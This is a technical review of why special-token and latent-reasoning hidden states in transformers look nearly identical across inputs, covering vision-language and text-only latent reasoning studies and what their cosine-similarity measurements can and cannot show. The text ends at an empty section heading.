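# Near-identical hidden states of special tokens across different inputs in transformers

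## What are special tokens, and what does it mean for their hidden states to be alike?

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a type of neural network. A transformer cuts its input into tokens (words, pieces of words or, for images, small square patches) and computes a list of numbers, called a hidden state, for each token at each layer. Special tokens don't stand for any piece of the input. Engineers add them to mark where a text starts, to give the network extra positions to compute in, or to let it work through intermediate steps without writing words. In several recent models, the hidden states of such tokens are nearly the same whatever the input. In *What's Holding Back Latent Visual Reasoning?*, for instance, Viveiros, Gonçalves and colleagues (2026) found average similarities between 0.82 and 0.98 in four models, on a scale where 1 means that two hidden states, treated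 as vectors, point in exactly the same direction.

Whether such sameness is a discovery or a triviality depends on the kind of token, and on which vectors one compares.

### Tokens, layers and hidden states

A model starts from a table that holds a fixed vector, called an embedding, for each token in its vocabulary. The embeddings of the input tokens then pass through a stack of layers. *Think before you speak* (Goyal, Ji and colleagues, 2023) describes a layer as a function that takes K vectors and returns K vectors, one for each of the K tokens so far. A token's hidden state is the vector at its position after a given layer, so each token in a 12-layer model has twelve hidden states. To produce the next token, the model multiplies the last token's final hidden state by an output matrix, which gives a score for every token in the vocabulary.

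In each layer, attention moves information between positions, and a feedforward network then transforms the vector at each position separately. For attention, the layer computes a query, a key and a value vector from each token's current state. The dot product of one token's query with another token's key gives a score. The softmax function turns these scores into positive weights that sum to 1, and the first token receives the weighted average of the values. A residual connection adds this average to its current state, so the new state includes the old one.

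Models that generate text restrict attention with a causal mask. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the whole operation as

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d + M) V

where Q, K and V stack the queries, keys and values of all tokens, d is the length of a key vector and M is the mask. The entry of M for tokens i and j is 0 if j stands at or before i, and minus infinity if j comes later. A score of minus infinity gets a weight of exactly zero. The reason for the restriction is practical: the model writes from left to right, and at the moment of writing the later tokens do not exist yet.

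A token's hidden state therefore depends only on that token and the ones before it. *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention* (2026) includes this property in its formal definition of the hidden state. Software for running these models also relies on it, storing the keys and values of past tokens for reuse because later tokens can't change them.

### The kinds of special token

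- A start token is a fixed marker that many language models have at the very beginning of every sequence.
- A classification token also stands at the front, in models such as the text model BERT, where its final state serves for predictions about whole sentences, as *Applied Causal Inference Powered by ML and AI* (2024) explains.
- Registers are learned vectors that Darcet, Oquab and colleagues (2023), in *Vision Transformers Need Registers*, added to image models independently of the image; the model computes with them and drops them at the output.
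- A soft prompt is a short series of learned vectors that Lester, Al-Rfou and Constant (2021), in *The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning*, put in front of the text, one series per task, while they left the rest of the model frozen.
- A pause token is a dummy token; Goyal and colleagues append 10 or 50 copies of it to a question and ignore the model's outputs until the last copy.
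- A latent token is a position at which the model takes its own last hidden state as the next input instead of emitting a word.

Registers and pause tokens are placeholder tokens, which are vectors that stay the same for every input and give the model more positions to compute in. *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?* (2026) describes registers this way. Latent tokens differ because the model computes their vectors for each input instead of looking them up in a table.

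### The latent-token loop

Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues introduced the method in *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space* (2024) and named it Coconut, for "chain of continuous thought". They started from chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a model writes out its intermediate steps before it answers. To write each word, the model turns a hidden state into scores over the vocabulary, selects one word, and continues from that word's embedding. According to *The Weight of Silence* (2026), a study of latent reasoning in chess, if the hidden state represented several plausible next steps, this selection discards all but one.

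Coconut removes the bottleneck for part of the sequence. The loop runs as follows.

1. The model processes the question in the ordinary way, and a start marker follows it. Hao and colleagues insert the marker themselves; in the vision-language models that Viveiros and colleagues examined, the model generates it.
2. The start marker passes through all the layers. The model does not convert its last hidden state into a word. That vector becomes the input at the next position, in the place where a word's embedding would otherwise stand.
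3. The new position passes through all the layers as well and yields another last hidden state, which becomes the input after that. In the vision-language models this goes on for a fixed number of steps, for example 6 to 12.
4. An end marker closes the block. Hao and colleagues tried a small classifier that determined when to stop and, alternatively, a constant number of steps. The two worked about equally well, so they kept the constant number.
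5. The model returns to words, and every word from then on can attend to the latent positions.

Here e(x) is the embedding of token x, and hₜ is the last hidden state at position t. If the start marker is at position i, the inputs up to a latent position t are e(x₁), …, e(xᵢ), hᵢ, hᵢ₊₁, …, hₜ₋₁. Coconut takes each h after the model's final normalisation step, which keeps it from growing too large to use as an input. Some later models also apply a learned projection to h before using it as an input, as Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) note in their general formula for the loop in *Imagination Helps Visual Reasoning, But Not Yet in Latent Space*.

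The same vector is therefore the output of the last layer at one position and the input to the first layer at the next. *Do Latent Tokens Think?* (2025) uses the term "latent token" for the output, the final-layer state before the model would project it onto the vocabulary.

### Cosine similarity, and three things it can compare

The standard measure of likeness between two vectors a and b is the cosine of the angle between them:

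cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

The numerator is the dot product (multiply the vectors coordinate by coordinate and add up the results), and the denominator is the product of their lengths. The ratio is 1 for vectors pointing in the same direction, 0 for vectors at right angles, and −1 for vectors pointing in opposite directions.

The vectors a = (3, 1, 0) and b = (3, 0, 1) have dot product 3·3 + 1·0 + 0·1 = 9. Each has length √10, so their cosine is 9/10, or 0.9, an angle of about 26 degrees. Doubling a to (6, 2, 0) leaves the cosine at 0.9, because cosine doesn't depend on length. The similarity comes entirely from the large first coordinate the vectors share, since the other two add nothing to the dot product. Large shared coordinates can also produce a high cosine between real hidden states, which have hundreds or thousands of coordinates.

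A study that reports "high similarity" may have compared any of three pairs of things.

The comparison at issue here is between states of the same token on different inputs. Ethayarajh (2019), in *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?*, defined it for ordinary words. He took a word such as "dog" from n different sentences, computed its hidden state in each at a chosen layer, and averaged the cosine over all pairs:

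self-similarity = 1/(n² − n) · Σ cos(hⱼ, hₖ), summed over all j ≠ k

If the layer doesn't use context, the word has the same vector in every sentence and the value is 1. The same formula gives cross-input similarity when a special token replaces the word and whole inputs replace the sentences. Li and colleagues compute this similarity between latent tokens at the same loop step on different questions and images.

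Within-sequence similarity compares different special tokens on one input, such as the second latent token with the fifth. Li and colleagues compare all the latent tokens of one input and then average over inputs, while Viveiros and colleagues compare only each latent token with the next. Within-sequence similarity can be low when cross-input similarity is high, and vice versa. If a model produces the same four quite different latent tokens on every image, within-sequence similarity is low but cross-input similarity is 1, and the tokens carry no information about the image. If it instead repeats a single vector four times on each image, with a different vector for each image, within-sequence similarity is 1, but the tokens still distinguish the images, although three of the four are redundant.

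The last comparison follows one token on one input from layer to layer. A high value means that the layer changed the vector little. High values are common because each layer adds its output to the existing vector, and they don't show whether the vector depends on the input. Many studies, including Ethayarajh's, instead compute cross-input similarity separately at each layer and plot it against depth, which is easy to confuse with this comparison.

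The last hidden state at one latent token's position is the input at the next. Leaving aside any projection in between, the cosine similarity between neighbouring latent tokens is therefore also the similarity between the input and output of the full stack of layers at one position. If neighbours grow more alike as the loop continues, the stack is changing the vector's direction less at each step. That by itself doesn't show whether a different image would have produced the same hidden states.

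### Which sameness is built in

A start token at the first position has the same embedding on every input. In a model with a causal mask, it can attend only to itself, so its attention weight is 1 and the output of attention is its own value vector. The feedforward network then acts on this position alone, so the state after the first layer is also the same on every input. The same reasoning applies to each later layer. Cross-input similarity is therefore 1 at every layer, apart from rounding errors, even in an untrained model with random weights.

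Lee (2025), in *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers*, also notes that no other token updates the first one, whose vector changes only through residual connections and feedforward networks. *What Layers When* (2025) points out that the start token therefore cannot accumulate information about the sentence, which rules out one explanation of its prominence in language models. Later tokens attend to it heavily, which makes it an attention sink, but the information they get from it is the same for every input.

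Zhu, Zare Zade and colleagues (2026), in *BOS Summary*, removed the mask for the start token alone, at one layer, while the model processed the prompt. The start token could then attend to the image and the question, and its state depended on them from that layer upwards. The researchers changed no weights and kept the mask for every other token, so the mask had been keeping the start token's state constant.

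The guarantee depends on the token's position and the attention mask, and has little to do with the token's name. BERT's classification token comes first but attends in both directions, so its state can vary with the text. Some language models have no start token, and *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (2025) includes models trained that way. In these models, the first position holds the first word of the text, so its state varies with that word but with nothing after it. A soft prompt placed before the text in a causal model has constant states for the same reason that a start token does. In the experiments of Lester and colleagues, the soft prompt's states could vary with the text because they used T5, whose encoder attends in both directions.

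All copies of a pause token share one embedding (1,024 numbers in the billion-parameter model of Goyal and colleagues), so their cross-input similarity is 1 by construction before the first layer. In later computation, the attention mask lets a pause token placed after the question attend to all of it, and the question's content can reach the token only through attention. The token's position can also shift its state slightly, since a longer question pushes it further back. If the states are still alike at the upper layers, the similarity reflects what the trained model draws from the question at those positions. The same holds for registers in an image model, which begin from fixed values and can attend to every patch.

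Latent tokens can vary even more between inputs. The first vector that the loop feeds back is the start marker's last hidden state, which has already passed through every layer with access to the question. This vector can differ between inputs before the latent position does any computation, and each further step can widen the difference. Nothing in the architecture forces latent tokens to be similar across inputs. High similarity among them, or among pause tokens that follow the question, is therefore an empirical finding about how the model uses its input at those positions, whereas the start token's similarity follows mathematically from the architecture.

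Similarity across inputs is also a bigger problem for latent tokens than for other special tokens, because latent tokens are meant to carry reasoning about a particular input. Hao and colleagues treat the fed-back vector as the current state of the reasoning and argue that it can hold several candidate next steps at once, as in a breadth-first search. The vision-language versions aim to represent intermediate images, such as a close-up of the relevant part of a photograph or a shape after a rotation. These next steps and images depend on the input, so the vectors should too. Li and colleagues found that the vectors were nearly the same across inputs and that changing them had little effect on the answers. They compare latent tokens in current methods to soft prompts or placeholders. As placeholders, latent tokens would be slower than pause tokens, because a model can process ten pause tokens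 in parallel in one pass, while each latent token has to wait for the one before it.

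## How alike are latent tokens across inputs in vision-language models?

In 2026 two teams measured how similar latent tokens are across inputs in vision-language models. Li and colleagues examined Mirage, LVR and Monet, while Viveiros and colleagues examined LVR, Monet, ILVR and LanteRn. Both teams found the tokens to be very similar. In Monet, however, the vectors that the latent tokens were trained to imitate were even more alike than the tokens themselves, so high similarity does not mean the same thing for every model.

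### The models and their training targets

Each training question for these models comes with a helper image, such as a close-up of the part of a photograph that contains the answer, or a map with the correct route drawn on it. The helper image is used to compute a target vector, called an oracle latent, for each latent token. The first phase of training pulls the model's latent tokens towards these targets, and later phases drop the targets. Every model except Monet uses teacher forcing in the first phase, meaning the input at each latent position is the previous oracle latent instead of the model's own previous state.

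When a user asks a new question, there is no helper image. The model is then free-running, which means it computes each latent token from the input and its own earlier latent tokens, as *Rethinking Latent Visual Reasoning* (2026) describes.

- Mirage comes from *Machine Mental Imagery* (Yang, Yu and colleagues, 2025), whose researchers averaged the features of the helper image's patches into a few vectors and trained the latent tokens to point in the same directions. They then dropped the targets and trained on the text alone, with the model's own latent tokens as inputs.
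- For LVR, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Visual Reasoning*, a different team from the one that later measured it, used the features of the patches inside a marked region of the original image as targets. Each latent token had to match one patch in squared distance, and at inference the team fixed the number of latent tokens at 4, 8 or 16.
- For Monet, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Monet*, first trained an intermediate model whose latent tokens could attend directly to the helper image, and saved those tokens as targets. They then trained a fresh copy to match the targets at every layer without the helper image, feeding it its own latent tokens throughout.
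- ILVR, from *Interleaved Latent Visual Reasoning with Selective Perceptual Modeling* (Dong, Wang and colleagues, 2025), alternates between text and blocks of eight latent tokens, and each block has its own helper image. A slowly updated copy of the model picks out the eight features of that image most similar to the question and the reasoning so far, and these become the targets.
- For LanteRn, Viveiros, Gonçalves and colleagues (2026), in *LanteRn*, averaged the features of a marked region into a fixed number of vectors, which the latent tokens had to match in squared distance. Reinforcement learning followed, with rewards for a correct answer and the right format but no targets for the latent tokens.

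The reported results gave some reason to think that the latent tokens carried visual evidence. Wang and colleagues reported that Monet scored 83.3% on V\*, a benchmark about small details in photographs, against 76.4% for the model they started from. Yang and colleagues concluded from their own analysis that Mirage's latent tokens contain meaningful visual cues.

### Same position, different inputs

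Li and colleagues published their measurements in February 2026 and presented them at the machine-learning conference ICML that year. They treat latent reasoning as a causal chain in which the input shapes the latent tokens and the latent tokens shape the answer. To test the first link, they replaced both the image and the question with another pair and measured how much the latent tokens changed.

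For LVR and Monet, they sampled 100 questions from five benchmarks: V\*, MME, OCRBench-v2, MME-RealWorld-Lite and TableVQA. The tasks range from finding a small object in a large photograph to reading text and comparing values in a table. Mirage needs fine-tuning for each kind of task, so they tested it on the spatial-planning puzzles its developers had released, which involve finding a route around obstacles such as frozen lakes. They kept only the inputs on which a model produced latent tokens. A model may seldom produce them on inputs unlike its training data. For example, Viveiros and colleagues found that ILVR produced latent tokens on only 1.1% of questions from GQA, a benchmark of multi-step questions about images.

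Li and colleagues compared latent tokens at the same step across inputs and found high similarity in all three models. The similarity rose as the loop went on. In the two models tested on mixed benchmarks, it was also high between tasks, so a latent token from a question about a table pointed in much the same direction as one from a question about a street scene.

Within a single input, LVR's tokens became nearly the same by the second step. Monet's were distinct at first but lost most of their differences by the fifth, while Mirage's were hard to tell apart throughout. Although LVR converged fastest, some of its tokens still differed partly between inputs late in the loop. Monet converged more slowly, but its tokens ended up highly uniform across inputs.

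Li and colleagues set no numerical threshold for "collapse" and judge from plots of these similarities whether it has happened by a given step. The Mirage result also needs some caution because its inputs were all puzzles of one kind, and a model that read every map correctly might still produce rather similar vectors for them.

### The comparison with ordinary tokens

To check whether all hidden states in the final layer are this similar, Li and colleagues made the same comparison for text tokens, image tokens and the model's state just after the input. All three had low similarity across inputs and tasks. Within a single answer, the first 16 text tokens were also far less similar to one another than the latent tokens were.

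Monet and a comparison model, CapImagine, both started from the open vision-language model Qwen2.5-VL-7B. CapImagine was trained on a filtered part of Monet's data, with captions in place of the helper images, so it learned to describe a close-up in words where Monet would produce latent tokens. The hidden states of those words had consistently low similarity across inputs. The base model and the type of question therefore can't by themselves explain why Monet's latent tokens are so similar across inputs.

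Text tokens are an imperfect control for latent tokens. At the third position of an answer, one text may have "red" and another "the". These words have different embeddings, and the final states at that position must yield different next words, so the states would differ even if the model had taken little from the image. Latent positions have neither source of variation. A closer control would take the same word in answers to different questions, as Ethayarajh did, or a fixed marker placed after the question. The state just after the input may be a control of the second kind, because every prompt in Qwen's chat format ends with the same few tokens. If the researchers read the state there, identical tokens had clearly different states on different inputs.

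Li and colleagues infer from the high similarity that the latent tokens encode little information from the image or the question. At this stage, that is a hypothesis. They measured the cosine similarity between the vectors without subtracting the component that hidden states in a layer commonly share. That component can inflate the cosine similarity between any two hidden states in the layer.

### Latent tokens against their targets

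In a study published in May 2026, Viveiros and colleagues, who also developed LanteRn, compared the latent tokens with the vectors they were supposed to match. They used 300 held-out questions from VisCoT, a dataset in which a box marks the region of the image needed to answer each question. VisCoT was the main source of training data for LVR, LanteRn and Monet. ILVR was trained on other data, so these questions were less similar to its training data.

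For each question the team computed the oracle latents by the model's own method, then let the model run freely and recorded the latent tokens it predicted. They joined all the latent tokens of one question end to end into a single long vector and computed the cosine for pairs of questions. If a₁, …, a_K are the latent tokens for one question and b₁, …, b_K those for another, this gives

cos(A, B) = Σ aₖ · bₖ / (√Σ|aₖ|² · √Σ|bₖ|²), with each sum over the K positions

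When all the tokens have the same length, the result is the unweighted average of the K same-position cosines. It therefore combines early and late steps, and can't show whether similarity rises along the loop. It also leaves out comparisons between different positions, such as the second token of one question and the fifth of another.

| Model | Similarity among predicted latents | Similarity among oracle latents |
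|---|---|---|
| ILVR | 0.82 | 0.33 |
| LVR | 0.85 | 0.22 |
| LanteRn, before reinforcement learning | 0.98 | 0.60 |
| LanteRn, after reinforcement learning | 0.97 | 0.60 |
| Monet, before reinforcement learning | 0.91 | 0.96 |
| Monet, after reinforcement learning | 0.91 | 0.96 |
| LanteRn, retrained and tested on rotation puzzles | 0.98 | 0.90 |

On VisCoT, the targets of ILVR, LVR and LanteRn varied much more than the predictions did. LVR had the widest gap, with a cosine of 0.22 (about 77 degrees) between targets and 0.85 (about 32 degrees) between predictions. For every model, in at least 99% of comparisons, the latents predicted for one question were closer to those predicted for an unrelated question than to their own target (oracle) latents.

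Reinforcement learning barely changed the similarity. This result is more informative for Monet than for LanteRn, because Wang and colleagues designed a method for Monet that lets the reward for a correct answer act on the latent tokens directly, whereas LanteRn's reward reaches them only through the text that follows.

The differences among the oracle figures are harder to interpret. Averaging many patches removes much of what distinguishes them, which might explain why LanteRn's averaged targets are more alike than ILVR's selected features. LVR's low figure would also fit, since its developers matched each latent token to a single patch. But Viveiros and colleagues describe LVR's targets as averages too, and if they computed them that way, averaging alone can't explain the differences.

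### Why Monet is a different case

The table shows that ILVR, LVR and LanteRn failed to reproduce the variety in their training targets. Monet's targets, however, hardly varied. If Monet had reproduced them perfectly, its latent tokens would have had a cross-input similarity of 0.96, higher than the actual 0.91. The similarity of its latent tokens is therefore not, by itself, evidence that Monet failed to learn its targets, although the comparison with unrelated questions shows that it did miss them.

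The result is more surprising because those targets came from the intermediate model, whose latent tokens could attend to the helper image itself. Wang and colleagues had arranged the attention mask so that later text could access the helper image only through the latent tokens, in order to push visual detail into them. The tokens' final-layer states were still nearly the same from one question to the next, and lack of access to the relevant picture can't be the reason.

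Monet is also the only one of the four models in which the oracle and predicted latents are both final-layer hidden states. In the other three, the oracle latents are features from a vision encoder, while the predicted latents are final-layer hidden states of a language model. Unrelated vectors may typically be more similar in one set than in the other, which could explain part of the gap in the table. This is unlikely to explain all of it, because training pulls the hidden states towards the encoder's features, and if it had succeeded, both sets would have similar geometry. Still, the gap disappears in Monet, where both sets are the same kind of vector.

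The figure of 0.96 describes only the last layer, but Wang and colleagues trained Monet to match the targets at all layers. Viveiros and colleagues also tried replacing the model's latent tokens with targets from intermediate layers and with averages across layers, and saw no meaningful change in accuracy. They do not report how similar those other targets were across questions, so targets from earlier layers may vary more.

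The last row of the table comes from a dataset of puzzles that the same team built. Each puzzle shows a Tetris-like shape made of squares and a rotated copy. The model has to apply the same rotation to a second shape and choose the result from four options. The helper image is a colourless drawing that demonstrates the rotation. A vision encoder produces similar vectors for such drawings, which is why the oracle latents have an average similarity of 0.90. But the retrained LanteRn solved most of the puzzles when given these latents, so vectors with an average similarity of 0.90 can still differ in useful ways between inputs, at least when they come from an encoder.

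### From one step to the next

Viveiros and colleagues also plotted the cosine similarity between consecutive latent tokens on the same input. In all four models, consecutive predicted latents became more alike as the loop went on. The similarity between consecutive oracle latents stayed lower and steady in ILVR, LVR and LanteRn. Monet was again the exception, with its consecutive oracle latents growing more alike much as its predicted ones did.

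The team suggests that this may be because only Monet's oracle latents come from a loop, in which the intermediate model generated them one after another. A vision encoder computes the other models' targets without feeding anything back. LVR's targets, for instance, are features of image patches in their order within the marked region, and there is no reason to expect the seventh and eighth patches to resemble each other more than the first and second. If so, neighbouring latents converge wherever a model feeds its hidden states back to itself, even with the helper image available. The data fit this explanation but can't establish it, because only one model's targets come from a loop.

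Errors that build up along the loop may also contribute. To test this, the researchers gave LVR oracle latents for the first few steps and then let it continue alone. Without oracle latents, the cosine between a predicted latent and its target was 0.484 at the first step and 0.430 at the seventh. With oracle latents for the first six steps, the cosine at the seventh was 0.478. Accumulated error therefore accounts for a loss of about 0.05 at that step, but most of the distance from the target was already present at the first step, before any error could accumulate. The test supports the explanation only indirectly, because it measures closeness to the target rather than similarity between neighbouring latents.

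The plots by Li and colleagues show that similarity across inputs also rises along the loop, so the sequences for different questions approach much the same direction. The step-to-step curves can't show this, because neighbouring tokens could converge on a different vector for each input. Li and colleagues also observe that some of LVR's tokens stay partly distinct, which agrees with the table, where LVR has a lower cross-input similarity than Monet despite converging sooner within a sequence.

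### What the two designs can support

The agreement between the two studies is good evidence that the similarity is real for LVR and Monet, the models they both measured, because they used different questions and summarized the similarity in different ways. The first study used five benchmarks, so a single type of question is unlikely to have produced the result. The second gives numbers for what the first only plots. The studies also used different controls. Ordinary tokens show that the final layer can hold varied states, and oracle latents show whether the models were trained to produce varied ones.

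Both teams changed the image and the question together, so any remaining variation between latent tokens could come from the image or from the question's wording or length. Which of these is the source matters a good deal for a model meant to imagine pictures. The published averages also don't show how the variation is distributed. A mean similarity of 0.91 across the 44,850 pairs from 300 questions could describe a single cloud of vectors or several tight groups some distance apart.

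Both teams also measured the final-layer state, which the loop feeds back. But the answer tokens attend to the latent positions at every layer, so two latent tokens that are nearly identical in the final layer could still supply different information in earlier layers.

Neither team reports measuring the base model before any latent training, with its own hidden states fed back in the same way. If those states also converged, the feedback loop would be a more likely cause than the training targets. All four models in the table descend from the Qwen2.5-VL family, at sizes of 3 and 7 billion parameters, so models with a different base might behave differently. Li and colleagues limit their conclusion to current implementations and do not reject latent reasoning in general.

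The step from similarity to missing information is the weakest part of the argument, as a simple calculation shows. Suppose that every latent vector is the sum of a part m, shared by all inputs, and a part d that is specific to one input. If the specific parts all have the same length and are at right angles to m and to one another, the cosine between any two latent vectors is

|m|² / (|m|² + |d|²)

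At a cosine of 0.98, the input-specific part, d, is about one-seventh as long as the shared part. At 0.82, it is nearly half as long. The formula gives only the relative size of d, not its content, which could be noise or could identify the object in the picture. Later layers can also amplify a small component if training makes it useful. Learning what d contains requires trying to recover the input from it. To test whether d matters, one has to replace the latent tokens and see whether the answer changes.

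Li and colleagues also suggest in their abstract that latent tokens do not effectively attend to the input, but cosine similarity does not measure attention. *Beyond Visual Memory* (June 2026) examined attention directly and found that the model attends to the image at latent positions, though more narrowly than at the positions where it writes the answer.

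## Do text-only latent tokens and placeholder tokens show the same pattern?

There is much less evidence for text-only models. Three papers report that latent tokens "collapse" in Coconut or CODI, the two most-studied text-only methods. Only one compares latent tokens across different inputs, and it plots twenty samples without giving a similarity value. The other two compare different latent tokens on the same input. Direct measurements of pause tokens and other placeholders are even rarer, although experiments with rows of dots show that the dots' hidden states vary with the question.

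### How Coconut and CODI train their latent tokens

Most of this work uses GSM8K-Aug, a set of about 385,000 school maths problems whose solutions are strings of short expressions, such as 12 × 3 = 36 followed by 9 × 2 = 18. A Coconut model first learns to write out these expressions. Training then replaces them one at a time, each with two latent tokens. When Wei, Liu and colleagues (2025) reproduced the method in *SIM-CoT*, they replaced one expression every three passes through the data, up to a fixed maximum, and then trained for fifteen more passes. The loss covers the remaining text and the answer but sets no target for the latent tokens.

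CODI, which Shen and colleagues introduced in 2025, has no such curriculum. One model learns two tasks together. As the teacher it writes out the steps and the answer, and as the student it runs through a fixed number of latent tokens, often six, and writes only the answer. The loss is

L = L_student + L_teacher + λ · L_match

The first two terms measure errors in predicting the text. L_match measures the distance between the student's and teacher's hidden states at the answer position, and λ sets that term's weight.

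Descriptions of L_match differ on where it applies the matching. *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026) places it at specific reasoning steps. *Structural Process Supervision for Latent Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which builds its PMPS method on this loss, places it only at the answer. If the second description is right, CODI's latent tokens have no target of their own either, and training shapes them only through their effect on later text.

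The latent tokens in Coconut and CODI have no targets, so they can't be compared with oracle latents the way the vision-language models' tokens were. The only argument that they should differ across problems is that different problems need different steps.

### Coconut on different inputs

Liu, Min and Cheng (2026) made the only comparison between inputs, in *Latent Thoughts Tuning*. They trained Coconut on Llama-3.1-8B, an open 8-billion-parameter language model, and gave it six latent tokens on each of twenty test samples. They recorded the vector that entered the model at each latent position and projected the vectors onto three dimensions with principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions in which points vary most. After two steps, the points for different samples nearly coincided.

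Liu and colleagues' own method, LT-Tuning, mixes each hidden state with a weighted average of word embeddings before feeding it back. With this mixing, the hidden states of different samples stayed apart up to the sixth token, whereas without it they started apart and gradually converged. Because LT-Tuning's latent tokens varied across inputs, they must have come after the question, even though Liu and colleagues write that they "prepend" them. The causal mask would make latent tokens placed before the question identical on every input.

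Accuracy was lower where the points converged. On the 8-billion-parameter model, Coconut averaged 41.5% over four maths benchmarks, against 61.7% for a model that wrote its steps out. LT-Tuning scored 68.8% with the mixing and 61.6% with pause tokens instead of latent tokens. Without the mixing, its latent tokens were made from raw hidden states, and it scored 45.3%, so these did worse than plain placeholders. Coconut did better on a 3-billion-parameter model, averaging 50.3%, about the same as written reasoning. There is no plot for that model, so it is unclear whether the samples converged there too.

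A three-dimensional plot can leave out most of the variation between vectors. Suppose twenty vectors are built as in the earlier calculation, from a shared part and input-specific parts at right angles to one another. Their differences spread evenly over 19 directions, so the plot shows only 3/19 of the variation, or about 16%. Axes wide enough for a scattered set of points also shrink a moderately spread set to a dot. The plot is therefore fair evidence that Coconut's latent tokens varied much less between samples than LT-Tuning's, but it can't show whether the cosine similarity between Coconut's tokens was 0.8 or 0.99, and twenty samples is a small number.

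### Different tokens on one input

Wei and colleagues found that Coconut's training became unstable as they added latent tokens. They count in "latents" of two tokens each. Accuracy generally improved from one latent to four, then dropped sharply with the fifth, to 12.5% at its worst. To find out what had happened, they measured the average Euclidean distance between the latent tokens z₁, …, z_K of one sequence:

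Dist = 2/(K(K − 1)) · Σ |zᵢ − zⱼ|, summed over all pairs i < j

In normal runs this distance grew from 20.30 with one latent to 28.34 with five, but in a failed run with five latents it was only 4.21.

Distances depend on the lengths of the vectors, so they don't translate directly into cosines. Wei and colleagues also report the average distance from the latent tokens to the centre of the vocabulary's embeddings, which was 28.34 in the normal five-latent run and 39.39 in the failed one. These figures allow a rough conversion. If every token lay at the average distance C from the centre and at the average distance D from every other token, the cosine between two tokens, as seen from the centre, would be

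1 − D² / (2C²)

This gives 0.50 for the normal run and 0.99 for the failed one, so the failed run's latent tokens were nearly identical to one another.

The measurement doesn't show that the failed run's latent tokens were also the same from one problem to the next. When the researchers multiplied these tokens by the output matrix, the top-scoring words were mostly numbers, with almost no operators such as + or −, but the numbers could still have differed between problems.

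In the PMPS paper of September 2026, Li and colleagues took 100 random test problems from GSM8K-Aug and used cosine similarity to compare the six latent tokens of each problem with one another. The base model was GPT-2, a small language model with 124 million parameters. They tested CODI and a version of SIM-CoT. Wei and colleagues had proposed SIM-CoT to fix the instability. During training, it adds a second network that has to reconstruct one written step from each latent token. The figures are averages over the 100 problems.

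| Model | Latent tokens compared, always on the same problem | Mean cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|
| CODI | first, third and fifth | 0.693 |
| CODI | second, fourth and sixth | 0.800 |
| CODI | odd-numbered with even-numbered | 0.250 |
| SIM-CoT | the earlier tokens | 0.591 |
| SIM-CoT | the last three | 0.805 |

CODI's latent tokens alternated between two groups on all 100 problems, so whether they count as highly similar depends on which pairs are compared. The average similarity over all 15 pairs is 0.45. Viveiros and colleagues compared each latent token only with the next one in their vision-language models. In CODI, adjacent tokens always belong to different groups, so that measure would give about 0.25 and make the tokens look diverse, even though the second and fourth are much alike.

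One example from PMPS suggests that the repeated tokens still depend on the problem. A woman spends $500 on material for a brooch and $800 on a jeweller, then pays 10% of the total for insurance. The correct steps give 1,300, then 130, then 1,430. PMPS multiplied each latent token by the output matrix and listed the top-scoring words. The top word was 130 for all three of CODI's even-numbered tokens, while the odd-numbered ones gave mostly punctuation and the word "on". For SIM-CoT's last three tokens, the top word was 1300. Both models gave the wrong answer, 1,330.

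Both 130 and 1,300 are specific to this problem, so the tokens still carried information about the input even though they repeated one another. However, this is only one example, and the team picked it to show the two models failing.

The team interprets the alternation as a degenerate solution caused by the lack of supervision on the latent tokens. It could also be a division of labour. *Interpreting Latent CoT Reasoning as Dynamical Systems* (Duraipandian, Boyane and colleagues, 2026) reports that an earlier workshop paper, *Scratchpad Thinking* (2025), found that CODI alternates between storing values and computing with them. CODI's accuracy gives some support to this milder reading. In the PMPS team's own runs, it solved 40.86% of the GSM8K-Aug test problems, close to the 42.50% for GPT-2 writing its steps out. CODI thus had respectable accuracy despite the "collapse", whereas in Wei's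 failed run the collapse came with a breakdown.

The two papers' results for SIM-CoT also seem to conflict, but they can both be right because they come from different measurements on different models. Wei and colleagues report that SIM-CoT raised the average distance over all pairs to 32.81, the highest value they measured, in a model built on Coconut. The PMPS paper reports that the last three tokens were bunched together in a model built on CODI. Wei and colleagues also mention in an appendix that once the model has reached the answer, further latent tokens repeat it, and that they left these tokens out of their illustrations.

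SIM-CoT, LT-Tuning and PMPS propose competing methods, and each paper presents collapse as a fault of earlier methods that its own method avoids. This doesn't make the measurements wrong, but each team chose which run, model size and grouping of tokens to show. No two of the papers made the same measurement on the same model, so they don't confirm one another as the two vision-language studies do.

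### A larger study without a rival method

Duraipandian and colleagues, who were not promoting a method of their own, ran GPT-2 versions of Coconut and CODI on 8,792 problems from GSM8K, the benchmark on which GSM8K-Aug is based. They pooled the six latent tokens from every problem. Because the pool mixes inputs and positions, it provides evidence about similarity across both, but the evidence is indirect because they report no cosine similarity between inputs.

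In PCA plots of both models, the main directions of variation followed position in the loop, and the researchers conclude that they don't follow problem type. Early tokens gathered in one region and late tokens in another. Latent tokens at the same step must therefore share something substantial across different problems, which would raise their cross-input similarity. How much they differ in the remaining directions is unknown.

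The same study shows how much such plots depend on the projection method, since two projections of the same Coconut vectors suggest opposite patterns. Dynamic mode decomposition shows the states starting close together and spreading outwards by the sixth token. t-SNE, which preserves only which points are near neighbours, shows the sixth tokens in a compact cluster with the first ones scattered around the edge. *Capabilities and Fundamental Limits of Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026) supports an assumption in a proof with a PCA plot in which successive latent tokens draw closer together. That plot compares tokens along the loop, not across problems.

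None of this flatly contradicts the convergence Liu and colleagues saw. They used a model more than sixty times larger and report that Coconut's accuracy suffers most at that size.

The plots of CODI don't reproduce the odd-even pattern. PCA separates the first two tokens from the last three, and a third method, UMAP, groups the third and fourth tokens apart from the rest. But Duraipandian and colleagues also computed a measure on the full vectors, the cosine between one step's change and the next:

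cos(zₜ₊₁ − zₜ, zₜ − zₜ₋₁)

If a model alternates between two kinds of token, its hidden states move back and forth, so this cosine should be strongly negative. Assuming vectors of equal length, the averages in the PMPS paper imply values between about −0.8 and −0.9. The values for CODI were mostly negative, which fits, but the sign alone is weak support because even three unrelated vectors of equal length at right angles to one another give −0.5.

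### Pause, filler and register tokens

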